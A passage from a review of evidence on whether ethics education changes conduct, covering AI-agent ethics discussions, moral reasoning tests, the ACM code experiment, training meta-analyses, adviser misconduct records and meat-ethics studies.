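Reports of ethical issues are also ambiguous. If students who took modules report more of them, it may be because they notice problems that others miss or because they are more willing to call something an ethical issue. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving students who did and didn't take the modules the same project file with known problems and comparing what they find.

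### Discussions with AI agents

Role play takes a lot of staff time, because someone has to keep each group on track. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, used language models to do this. They divided 45 science and engineering undergraduates in South Korea into 15 groups of three. In each group, three AI agents played fellow students and a fourth acted as facilitator. All four ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

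The three participating agents played students with different outlooks. The social welfare student worried about people the technology might leave out, the philosophy student stressed duties and worst cases, and the engineering student wanted practical solutions. The human students knew these participants were AI.

The groups discussed a contact lens with a tiny camera that records what the wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. They played the engineers designing it and first identified the people it might affect. Each participant then wrote reviews of the product from the viewpoint of an assigned stakeholder, and the group used these to identify problems and propose solutions. Each stage took 10 to 15 minutes. In most stages, everyone had 90 seconds to type ideas before the facilitator gave people turns to explain their views and question each other. It then summarised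 the main points for the next stage.

Students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the discussion, using statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Average ratings rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences.

These numbers are more than twice the Toronto effect, but the comparison is misleading because Toronto's figure is the gain beyond that of a comparison group, and Seo and colleagues had no such group. The standard deviations may not be comparable either. Researchers often divide a before-and-after change by the standard deviation of individual changes, which is usually smaller than that of the scores. If Seo and colleagues did this, and students' before and after scores had a correlation of .7, a figure of 1.43 would shrink to about 1.1 when divided by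 the standard deviation of scores instead.

Students also had reason to rate themselves higher the second time. Between the two surveys, which asked the same questions, they heard what the study was for and spent an hour talking about ethics. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may have contributed and that they measured only immediate changes. Their result is good evidence that the students found the session eye-opening, but it doesn't show whether they would spot a problem in a different product a month later.

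The observations of the discussions are more informative than the scores. Students thought the AI agents agreed with them too readily, and rated their human peers higher for contribution, diversity of ideas and influence. Yet they directed 59 of 74 questions (80%) to the agents, compared with the 60% expected if questions had been spread evenly across the three agents and two human peers. Students explained that questioning a person, unlike questioning an AI, felt confrontational and might damage relations in the group.

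This is a drawback if the aim is to prepare people to speak up at work. The triage engineer has to disagree with a manager who can refuse her a promotion, and she can avoid practising that in a discussion where she can direct every awkward question to a machine. But agents could give shy students a safe place to start. Newer models would probably argue more forcefully if a teacher told them to, but students would still need to practise with people.

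### Tests of moral reasoning

The best-known alternative to asking students how ethical they feel is the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which James Rest developed to measure moral judgment. The current version presents five dilemmas. In one, a poor man whose family is starving considers stealing food from a rich man's warehouse. The test taker says what the man should do, then rates the importance of 12 considerations and ranks the top four.

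The score depends on the types of consideration a person finds important, not on the choice itself. Some considerations are about self-interest, such as whether the man will get caught, and others are about maintaining existing laws and norms. The highest type appeals to principles on which people could base a fair society. A consideration gets four points for being ranked first, three for second, two for third and one for fourth. The P score is the percentage of all points that go to principled considerations. Someone who ranked principled considerations first and third in every dilemma would give them six of the ten points each time, for a P score of 60. A newer score, N2, also reflects how much higher the person rates principled considerations than self-interested ones.

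The test is harder to fake than a confidence survey because it includes grand but meaningless statements to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive. But a high score only means that a person recognises principled considerations when someone else has written them down. At work, the engineer doesn't get a list of 12 considerations and has to think of patients who need an interpreter without being prompted.

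The DIT's dilemmas also have little to do with engineering. The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT) uses the same method with technical dilemmas. *Performance of Engineering Faculty on the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)* (2026) reports on giving the test to engineering teachers, whose scores could help researchers judge what to expect from students. Kopec and colleagues also list the Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE) and the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument.

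An older study using the DIT gives some reason for caution about ethics teaching in general. It compared engineering students who took a full-term ethics course, students who had ethics modules within an engineering course, and a control group that had neither. Scores rose by less than 0.2 standard deviations in the full-term course and fell slightly in the course with modules. Neither group improved more than the control group, so the small rise may have come from taking the same test twice.

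This result counts against any claim that a short module improves moral reasoning in general, but it doesn't prove that modules are useless. The DIT measures a general way of thinking that people develop over years, so a few hours on engineering cases would probably not change it much. Students might still learn something narrower that the test can't detect, such as asking who is missing from a data set.

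*Integration of Engineering Ethics* reports that after ethics lectures in their engineering courses, students said in a survey that they were more aware of ethical issues and better able to deal with them. But quizzes and the final exam showed that although they remembered the material well right after the lectures, they did poorly when they had to apply it.

Self-ratings can also hide learning. A student who has never heard of unequal error rates may believe she is good at spotting bias. After a course, she might be much better at it but give herself the same rating, because she now knows how much she used to miss. Asking students to solve a problem avoids this, as long as the evaluator knows what a good answer looks like.

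### A questionnaire for computing

Evaluations are difficult to compare when each team writes its own questions. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) tested a standard questionnaire of about 30 statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They gave it to 474 computing students and professionals in the United States and a revised version to another 464. They then checked which statements people tended to answer alike, because those probably reflect the same attitude.

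Most of the groups of statements formed reliable scales. One measures personal effectiveness, such as confidence in raising ethical concerns in a team. Another measures system responsiveness, which is whether people believe that colleagues and employers take such concerns seriously. A third measures techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself. But the researchers could not build a reliable scale for recognising the limits of computing, something many ethics courses try to teach.

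They also asked people with work experience whether they had encountered an ethical concern on the job and, if so, whether they had acted on it. People who valued ethics training and the views of marginalised groups were slightly more likely to have noticed a concern. Among the 132 people included in the analysis of who acted, those with higher scores for effectiveness and responsiveness were more likely to have done so. The associations were small, with standardised coefficients between .12 and .21, where 0 means no association. People's experiences could also have shaped their attitudes, since an engineer whose manager fixed the problem she reported is likely to believe that employers respond.

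People who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism scored higher for personal effectiveness (.30) and system responsiveness (.27). They also scored higher for techno-solutionism (.17). Padiyath and colleagues worry that courses may be teaching students to see ethical problems as technical puzzles. One of the techno-solutionism statements is that the right techniques can always correct bias in a data set. An engineer who believed that might see little harm in releasing the triage software now and correcting it later.

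People who take such courses may have been more optimistic to begin with, which could explain the association. The survey recorded only whether they had taken a course, not their attitudes beforehand. A higher score for system responsiveness also may not be an improvement. If students leave a course believing that employers listen, and their own employer doesn't, they may be less prepared than they think.

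### Which outcomes the studies measured

Most of the evaluations measured interest or confidence, which fall below all four outcome levels, from awareness to conduct.

| Study | What students did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard pilot | Gave opinions of the session | None |
| Northeastern | Rated agreement with statements | None |
| Toronto, 2022 and 2023 | Rated their interest and confidence | None |
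| Toronto placements | Described their experience at work | Awareness and conduct, by self-report |
| AI-agent discussions | Rated their own sensitivity | Awareness, by self-report |
| Older DIT comparison | Ranked moral considerations | Reasoning |

Interest and confidence may still matter. A student who finds ethics dull is unlikely to look for problems in her own work. Confidence could help an engineer raise a well-founded concern, but it could also lead her to settle a question she should have taken to a lawyer or a nurse.

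The studies leave largely untested the main hope behind embedded modules, which is that students who discuss ethics in one technical course will think about it in the next without a philosopher there to remind them. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), which argues for adding ethics to courses on the theory of computing, states that nobody seems to have tested this for such courses. As a simple test, a teacher in a later course could set an ordinary programming assignment with a hidden disparity in the data, say nothing about ethics, and count how many students with and without earlier modules mention the disparity.

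## What experiments on hypothetical decisions found

Showing software developers a code of ethics made no detectable difference to what they said they would do, although the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Training seems to do more. In pooled studies of ethics courses for scientists, people usually score somewhat higher afterwards, but the gains are about half as large when someone other than the teacher reports them. There is much less evidence about people who build AI. In the best experiment, engineers given better data built less biased models, but most of those given written technical advice did not follow it.

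### Showing developers the ACM code

ACM intends its code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States, most of them over 40. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that the culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text.

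Everyone then read 11 vignettes and chose which of two actions they would take in each, or answered "unsure". The researchers had first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions in their own work, but concluded that participants might not remember any or might not want to discuss them. They therefore adapted seven vignettes from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, and four from an earlier study of business students. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly whenever their software detected an official emissions test. Participants had to decide whether to write software that would evade a test.

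McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals. To check whether some students had ignored the code, they looked at who had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. Only two students had done neither, and excluding them did not change the results. The headline of the university's announcement, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, overstates the finding. Murphy-Hill is more careful in the same announcement, saying that the team was "unable to find any effect".

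The emissions vignette shows how much the experiment could have missed. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43%) chose option A, as did 21 of the 56 who did not (38%). The paper does not give the options' wording, but A must have been to write the cheating software. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story were willing to write it, and only 16 students chose anything other than B. At least three of those 19 must therefore have chosen B, so B cannot have been the dishonest choice.

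The professionals who saw the code were therefore about five percentage points *more* willing to cheat, a gap that can easily arise by chance in groups of this size. By our calculation, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 13 points less willing to 24 points more. So the code is very unlikely to halve the share of developers who would cheat. It could still cut the share from 38% to about 24%, which would be worthwhile for a page of text, or it could increase the share.

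The largest gap among professionals was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 71% of those who saw the code chose option A, compared with 50% of those who did not. On its own, this difference would be statistically significant (p is about .02, by our calculation). But even if the code had no effect, there would be about a 23% chance of getting at least one result that strong in 11 such tests. The students showed no similar gap, with 45% choosing A after seeing the code and 47% without it. McNamara and colleagues were right to adjust for the number of tests, though the adjustment also makes real effects harder to detect.

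A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment was trained to use the code by practising on cases, discussing them or getting feedback on answers. The comparison group had also just heard that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder. It therefore provides very little evidence about a course in which students spend several weeks using the code on cases.

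The vignettes also restricted people's answers. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have chosen "unsure" because they would have taken neither of the actions offered. The engineer with the triage software might want two days to find out how well nurses rank the same patients, but she couldn't say so if her only choices were "release" and "delay".

Participants also risked nothing by giving an honourable answer. Records of real conduct, such as those of financial advisers, avoid this problem. Still, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would write the cheating software, even though all but five of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation. Evidently, people responding to vignettes will sometimes admit that they would do things they know they shouldn't.

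### Students who knew the Volkswagen scandal

After the vignettes, McNamara and colleagues asked participants whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students (27%), a statistically significant difference (p = .013). The researchers suggested that developers might make better decisions if they saw the connection between their own choices and well-known scandals.

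Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a review with the same title as the study, took this as encouragement to teach with news stories. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly uses memorable stories to engage people who are not already enthusiastic about responsible AI.

This result doesn't prove that news cases are good teaching material, though they may well be. The study didn't randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow news about corporate fraud may already care more about it. The order of the questions also matters, since a student who had just agreed to write cheating software might not want to mention that it reminded him of a famous crime. The numbers are also tiny. If both groups had been equally willing, we would expect three or four of the 19 to agree, so the finding depends on the answers of about four people. Only one professional mentioned the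 scandal, so we can't check whether the pattern holds among professionals.

Even if knowing the Volkswagen story did change the students' answers, the question was about nearly the same story, and they had already learned how it ended. A teacher needs to know whether the case helps students with a problem that looks different, such as a model that performs well only on the data a regulator will inspect. A teacher could easily test this by giving half a class the Volkswagen case and the other half an unrelated case of the same length, then asking everyone about the model problem a month later.

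### Pooled studies of ethics training

Most controlled research on ethics training comes from science, medicine and business. Each study uses its own test, so reviewers convert the results to standardised effect sizes, like the 0.58 for Toronto's modules. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. With an effect of 0.4, the average trained person would score higher than about 66% of an untrained group, compared with 50% if the training did nothing.

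In 2009, Antes and colleagues pooled 26 evaluations of ethics training in the sciences. Watts and colleagues published a larger analysis in 2017, but it included the earlier studies, so it is not an independent check on them. *Evidence Review of Business Ethics Interventions* (Gulseren and Turner, 2019) summarises both analyses. It lists 150 studies for Watts and colleagues, but that is probably the number of separate results, since one study often reports several. It describes the overall effect in Antes and colleagues as moderate, which means between .3 and .7 on its scale.

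The averages conceal large differences between studies, some of which appear below.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the study taught the course / did not | .61 / .29 | Antes and colleagues |
| Voluntary / compulsory training | .52 / .26 | Watts and colleagues |
| More than two trainers / one trainer | 1.07 / .36 | Watts and colleagues |
| Trainers with above-average / below-average expertise | .87 / .35 | Watts and colleagues |
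| Participants without / with earlier ethics training | 1.13 / .46 | Watts and colleagues |
| Moderately / highly complex cases | .66 / .33 | Watts and colleagues |

The first row matters most for anyone thinking of adopting a course that worked elsewhere. People who design a course and teach it themselves may teach it better, but they also know what the test will cover and have a reason to publish good results and leave poor ones unpublished. A university that adopts someone else's course should probably expect a result nearer .29 than .61. Even the .29 is uncertain, because results in that group varied widely and some were probably close to zero.

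The difference in effect between voluntary and compulsory training is a problem for curriculum designers, who usually want to reach everyone. Volunteers may learn more because they are interested, in which case making the same course compulsory would reduce its average effect. A compulsory course might still do more good in total, since it would reach people who would not have signed up.

Antes and colleagues also found that the most successful programmes were seminars separate from the regular curriculum, in which participants worked on realistic cases and practised making decisions. This may not count against embedded modules, because nobody assigned courses at random to be separate or embedded, and the separate seminars may also have had more time, keener participants and more experienced teachers. When helpful features usually occur together, a comparison based on one of them also picks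 up the effects of the others.

Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, tried to deal with this by analysing several features at once. They used 75 effect sizes from 30 studies and tested 11 hypotheses stated in advance. They did not find the advantage found earlier for teaching each discipline separately. This removes one argument against putting engineers and lawyers in the same class, though it does not show that they learn more together.

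Katsarov and colleagues found that training worked best when learners were emotionally involved in working out how to deal with a problem. Purely intellectual discussion, which many teachers regard as the ideal, was significantly less effective. Yet in the analysis by Watts and colleagues, cases with little emotional content had an average effect of 1.03, while highly emotional cases had an average effect of only .20. Both findings could be true, since a student can care about solving a problem described in dry language. One of them could also be a fluke, because reviewers in this field have compared dozens of features using a limited number of studies. I would not design a course around any single result from these comparisons.

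The averages are harder to apply to decisions at work because of how researchers measured success. According to Gulseren and Turner, about 40% of the studies in the 2017 analysis examined training aimed at moral reasoning and judgment, 30% at awareness and knowledge, and 20% at moral character, which included how people saw themselves. The strongest effects were on knowledge and on how participants saw themselves ethically. These outcomes are not decisions, and they are probably the easiest to change in an afternoon.

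A separate analysis by Medeiros and colleagues of 83 studies of business ethics training found an average effect of .46 on "behavioural" measures and .16 on attitudes. The first figure may not reflect changes in conduct, because the behavioural category included moral reasoning and decision-making exercises, which people can do well on without behaving any differently at work.

Many studies also used scoring systems nobody had validated, according to two reviewers of research on preventing scientific misconduct interviewed in Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016). Some reports gave the number and length of the sessions but not what was taught, so nobody could repeat a course even if it had worked. Training on plagiarism seemed to do better than general training, perhaps because avoiding plagiarism is a narrow skill with fairly clear right answers.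 Evidence on ethics teaching is also fairly thin in medicine, which has more experience of controlled trials than most fields. Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, searched two medical databases up to June 2019 and found 26 studies with a comparison group or before-and-after measurements.

These averages help to interpret the ACM experiment. Suppose developers' willingness to cheat follows a bell curve, and training shifts it by .29 standard deviations, as a typical course taught by someone other than the study's author does. The share of professionals willing to write the emissions software would fall from 38% to about 27%. That drop is well within the range consistent with the experiment's results, so the experiment could easily have missed it. Detecting it reliably would take about 320 people in each group, and the experiment had 49 and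 56. A shift of .61 would lower the share to about 18%, which is unlikely given the data.

Training can also do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* reports an attempt to discourage practices that fall short of fraud but can make results misleading. The intervention did not work as intended, and it seemed to make participants somewhat more inclined to rationalise what they did. Some earlier courses had left trainees overconfident about handling ethical problems. The researchers concluded that changing institutions might achieve more than trying to change individuals.

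### Using an ethics method on a design task

In other experiments, people build or plan something, so researchers can examine their work as well as their questionnaire answers. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design*, studied five teams of four or five undergraduates at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. The teams had to invent a near-future product and make a prototype while using RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics. The steps go from reviewing the facts, through considering possible solutions and their likely effects on people, to making a decision and defending it.

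The students did not enjoy using the method. They cared more about whether their product would be useful, and doubted that anyone would need the documents they had to write. But the documents did record what each team had decided and why. Group discussion, which the teams added themselves, was a good way to raise ethical issues. The method did not settle who would be responsible if the product caused harm. Some teams said the question did not apply to a prototype, and others left responsibility with the user.

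Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an ethics method makes developers take more responsibility, even when they use it unwillingly. Their study cannot establish this because every team used the method. Teams told to spend the same time discussing their product's risks without any method might have done just as well. The researchers also expect the effect to disappear once nobody requires the method. That seems likely given the students' complaints, but the researchers did not follow the teams into a later project.

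The finding about written records is the more useful one. If the triage company required its engineers to write down which patients a release might harm, a later reviewer could at least see whether anyone had thought of those who need an interpreter. Datasheets are a related idea. They are standard documents that describe how a data set was collected and what it leaves out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) cites a study reporting that datasheets help machine learning engineers notice ethical issues in training data.

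*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes a much stronger experiment, in which about 400 machine learning engineers did a real programming task. Each had to build a model that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of information found on a job application. Around 80% of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and the others were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience. The models then made predictions for 20,000 new people who had already taken a maths test, so the researchers could measure the errors directly. They could also change only an applicant's gender and see whether the prediction changed.

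They randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group got data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample of people. Another got data without that flaw. A third got the flawed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The last group got the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

Better data helped most. About a third of its benefit came, unexpectedly, from engineers with good data putting in more hours and responding more to rewards for accuracy. The reminder about bias also made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing scattered errors rather than the consistent errors that put a whole group at a disadvantage.

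Among engineers given the technical paper, those who understood its advice reduced bias. Most did not understand it, however, and the group's models were worse overall than those from engineers given only the reminder. The successful engineers may have been more skilled to begin with, so their results don't prove that everyone would benefit from understanding the advice. Still, a clear explanation was not enough for most of the group. A teacher could use an exercise on the correction method to check that students can apply it before relying on them to do so.

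Cowgill and colleagues also tested the engineers for unconscious bias about gender and careers. Those who showed less bias did not write less biased code, and neither did women or engineers from minorities. This is a reason to be wary of judging a course by its effect on attitudes. But men's errors tended to resemble those of other men, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's.

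The lesson for the triage software may be to spend some of the training budget on records from patients who arrived with an interpreter. But the experiment tested only one kind of bias in one task, and the engineers knew what they were supposed to predict. They also had no manager pressing them to release the model, so the experiment cannot show whether training would help them argue for a delay.

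### Trials from 2025 and 2026

A limited search for randomised studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that tested responsible AI training for developers. The closest was *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a trial in a compulsory introductory computing course at a North American university. It was about how students use AI to learn, which is a different skill from building a safe system, but its design would also suit a test of developer training. The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four versions of a lab on using AI ethically. They tested the students immediately after the lab and again about six weeks later, in a supervised exam without access to AI.

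*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a framework for training people who build AI, along with policymakers and members of research ethics committees. Participants discuss dilemmas, review mock projects or incorporate ethics into a design. The organisers ran 11 pilot sessions, including one for 15 AI researchers and engineers in Serbia in June 2026. The pilots tested the materials but did not measure their effects. One pilot, though, involved 250 engineering students in France, in ten groups of 25. With that many groups, the organisers could have randomly chosen five to train first, given all ten the same flawed project to review, and compared how many problems each group found.

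## What records of real conduct show

Two studies of real conduct suggest that ethics teaching can change what people do. US investment advisers who passed an exam with more questions on rules and ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct than similar colleagues who passed a version with fewer. Students in California who discussed the ethics of eating meat bought less of it afterwards. Neither study involved people who build AI. The advisers also worked under conditions most AI professionals don't face, including a compulsory exam and public records of misconduct. The exam's content seemed to matter least at firms where misconduct was common.

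### Why conduct is hard to study

To find out whether training changes conduct, researchers need to know who had the training and what those people did later, often for a different employer. Universities usually know only who had the training, and employers only what their staff did. *Can ethics be taught?* (Roddel, 2019) quotes the accounting researcher Zachary Kowaleski, who calls this a "key barrier" to showing that ethics training works.

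People who choose training may also differ from those who don't, as with the AI safety fellowships. An engineer who takes an ethics elective and has a clean record ten years later might have had the same record without the course.

Researchers must also decide what counts as better conduct. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) point out in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* that it is hard to measure whether someone has become kinder, and that people don't always notice when they are choosing whether to be honest. The engineer with the triage software would be hard to score too, because delaying the release might be wise or an overreaction, depending on how well nurses rank the same patients without it. Researchers therefore tend to study conduct that nearly everyone agrees is wrong, such as fraud, or conduct that leaves a convenient record, such as a lunch receipt.

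### A change to an exam for investment advisers

In the United States, financial representatives must pass a set of exams, including the Series 66, before they can sell investment advice. The rules and ethics section of the Series 66 covers matters such as how advisers may charge, when they may hold clients' money, and their fiduciary duty to put clients' interests before their own. The technical section covers markets and types of investment.

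On 1 January 2010, the share of the exam covering rules and ethics fell from 80% to 50%. *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that the change followed calls for more technical training. Someone who took the exam in March 2010 could not choose the old version, so how much ethics an adviser had to study depended mainly on the exam date.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used this change to study misconduct. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other representatives who worked at US brokerage firms between 2007 and 2017. The misconduct records came from BrokerCheck, a public database of advisers' histories.

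Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same location and in the same year, because comparing everyone who passed the old exam with everyone who passed the new one could be misleading. For example, if a bank that pressed its staff to sell unsuitable investments expanded after 2010, it would have hired many people who had taken the new exam, and their bad records might be the bank's fault. Customers may also complain more in some places than others, or after a market crash. The researchers also took account of differences in qualifications and experience, according to MIT Sloan's press release on the study, *Can ethics be taught?* (2019).

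Advisers who had passed the old exam, which had more ethics content, were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. The difference is small in absolute terms because few advisers have recorded misconduct in a typical year. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used the same database and found yearly rates of 0.90% in counties with above-average incomes and education and 1.07% in counties below average on both. If 1% of advisers who took the new exam commit misconduct each year, the rate for the old exam would be 0.75%, or 2.5 fewer advisers per 1,000.

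That is only an estimate, since Egan and colleagues' data include brokers who never took the Series 66. But it is much closer to the truth than a figure based on the 8% of advisers with misconduct on their records. Those records cover whole careers, so taking a quarter of 8% would make the yearly effect look eight times as large.

Even so, a reduction of 2.5 per 1,000 would mean 250 fewer offenders a year among 100,000 advisers. Egan and colleagues found that the median settlement paid to customers was $40,000, so just changing the exam questions could have a considerable benefit.

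Because the rate is low, a university also can't easily test a single course this way. If it followed 200 graduates, it would expect two offenders a year without the training and one or two with it. By our calculation, a study would need to follow about 22,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.75%.

### Other explanations for the result

To test whether advisers who had studied more rules differed only because they knew more of them, Kowaleski and colleagues looked separately at fraud, theft and deception, which people know are wrong without studying for an exam. They found a similar difference between the two groups, and concluded that the exam affected what advisers regarded as acceptable as well as which rules they knew.

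Fear of punishment could also have produced this result. Someone who has spent weeks studying prohibited practices may have a clearer idea of what happens to people who get caught. Sutherland, quoted by MIT Sloan, suggests that ethics training can influence people by "increasing the value of their reputation" as well as by making misconduct psychologically harder. Clients benefit either way, but if the exam worked mainly by making advisers worry about their reputations, similar training may do less in a field with no public record of misconduct.

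The change could also have affected who became an adviser. A more technical exam might attract different people, and some candidates might have hurried to take the old version. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that such selection does not fully explain their result. Selection is less of a concern with a compulsory exam than with an elective course, because people who dislike ethics can't skip the exam and still get the job.

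Other differences between people who qualified at different times are harder to rule out. Some people passed the old exam during the financial crisis, which might have made them more cautious for years afterwards. Controlling for experience doesn't remove that possibility. The fairest comparison would be between people who qualified just before and just after the change, because they started in nearly the same conditions.

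The new exam had more technical material as well as less ethics, which also complicates the comparison. Advisers with more technical training might have sold more complicated products, which could have led to more complaints. The similar result for fraud and theft suggests this is not the whole explanation. Sutherland also notes that the study did not examine whether the extra technical training improved investment recommendations, so it can't show which version was better for clients overall.

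Misconduct records are imperfect too. SIFMA, the trade association for securities firms, objects in *Flawed Report Overstates Advisor Misconduct* that many successful customer claims are about investments that lost value and don't necessarily mean the adviser did anything wrong. SIFMA has an interest in making misconduct look rare, but the objection is reasonable. Mistaken records probably affect both exam groups at the same firm about equally, though, so they are more likely to hide a difference than to create one. The records also leave out misconduct that clients and regulators never noticed.

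### Firms where misconduct was common

The amount of ethics on the exam mattered most for the least experienced advisers. Kowaleski and colleagues think that learning about ethics early prepares people to behave well later. The exam's ethics content had little or no effect on advisers who had committed misconduct in their previous role. Egan and colleagues found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, so the exam apparently had the least effect on the advisers most likely to offend.

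The advisers' employers mattered as well. *Can ethics be taught?*, Walsh's article for MIT Sloan, reports that the choice of exam often made no difference to advisers at firms where misconduct was prevalent. The researchers suggest that misconduct spreads among colleagues and weakens the effect of training. If so, a company where misconduct is common can't expect to fix the problem by sending new recruits on an ethics course.

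Part of the weaker effect may instead be due to which advisers stayed at their firms. Advisers who had passed the old exam were more likely to leave employers during a scandal. At Wells Fargo, for example, they were the most likely to leave after the bank's millions of fake accounts became public in 2016. If the more ethical advisers leave a bad firm, comparing those who remain will make the old exam look less effective than it was.

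Walsh reports that taking the old exam made advisers 6.5% more likely to quit a firm that was about to face a major scandal. Those who left may have noticed early signs, such as aggressive selling or managers who ignored complaints.

Resigning means giving up a job, so it is better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. But it may do little for the firm's clients. According to Egan and colleagues, about half of advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, but 44% of those who lose them are working in the industry again within a year. They tend to join firms that already employ offenders. Ethics training could therefore help move honest advisers to honest firms without making clients of the worst firms any better off. Similarly, if the triage engineer resigned without telling anyone about the error rates, patients who needed an interpreter would still wait too long.

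### Students who discussed the ethics of eating meat

In 2017, Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran a controlled study of ordinary philosophy teaching. They assigned 1,332 students in four large classes at the University of California, Riverside, to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Two of Schwitzgebel's colleagues, Cokelet and Singer (a philosopher famous for his arguments against eating meat), expected the students who discussed meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, partly because his earlier research had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

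Students in the meat group read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an 11-minute video that argued for vegetarianism and included footage of factory farms. The charity group had similar tasks on charity, which made it a better comparison group than students with no ethics class.

Many students paid for food on campus with their ID cards. Schwitzgebel and colleagues obtained records of 13,642 purchases by 495 students, from before and after the discussions. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, because cheaper ones were often drinks and snacks. Among these larger purchases, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

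The change came from many students cutting down on meat a little. Among those with enough purchases to judge, only one who had bought meat before the class seemed to have become vegetarian afterwards. The researchers estimate that the effect lasted at least several weeks. It showed no sign of fading, but they had too few purchases to track it precisely.

Other results from the same study were weaker. The researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third used it, and about 10% of the users in each group bought something vegetarian. So few vouchers were used that the result can't rule out an effect of nearly six percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for each student's habits and for differences between the groups and periods, the effect on larger purchases remained statistically significant, but the plausible range ran from a large reduction in meat purchases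 to almost no reduction.

The assignment was not fully random either. Some students' groups depended on how they had enrolled in discussion sections, but they did not know the topics in advance. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians who had chosen that topic, so their enthusiasm may have helped.

Students' opinions also changed. After the discussions, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. But this belief only weakly predicted what students bought, with a correlation of -.13 with the share of their purchases containing meat. Even agreement with "I plan to choose non-factory farmed or vegetarian foods" had a correlation of only -.22, accounting for about 5% of the variation in purchases. A small number of receipts is an imprecise measure of someone's diet, so the true relationship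 is probably stronger. Still, these weak correlations are a reason not to treat students' stated intentions as evidence of conduct.

### Repeating the experiment

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) reports a repeat of the study in autumn 2019. This time the researchers recorded their main hypotheses and tests in advance. Not all the teaching assistants were vegetarian, and only half of the discussion sections saw the video. The researchers compared the purchase records of 113 students from the classes with those of 226 students who were not taking them.

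| Study and group | Meat in all purchases, before and after | Meat in purchases of $4.99 or more, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat discussion | 28% → 25% | 52% → 45% |
| 2017, charity discussion | 28% → 29% | 52% → 52% |
| 2019, meat discussion | 30% → 23% | 51% → 42% |
| 2019, not in the classes | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |

The effect appeared again and was at least as large, so the first study's result is less likely to be a fluke. However, the 2019 comparison was weaker in one respect, because students who choose philosophy may differ from those who don't.

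The video may have made some of the difference. Counting purchases of every size, meat purchases fell by about nine percentage points among students who saw it and by five among those who did not. The samples were small, so the gap could be due to chance. In the questionnaires, though, both groups' opinions changed by about the same amount. If the video did have an additional effect on purchases, an evaluator who relied on opinions would have missed it.

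Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the campus restaurants. Other experiments have produced different results on how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe one by Jalil and others, in which 215 economics students attended a session either on how meat affects the climate and health or on inequality. The share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54% after the climate session but returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. A larger randomised study, with more than 100,000 meal choices, found that information about meat and climate change reduced meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over three years.

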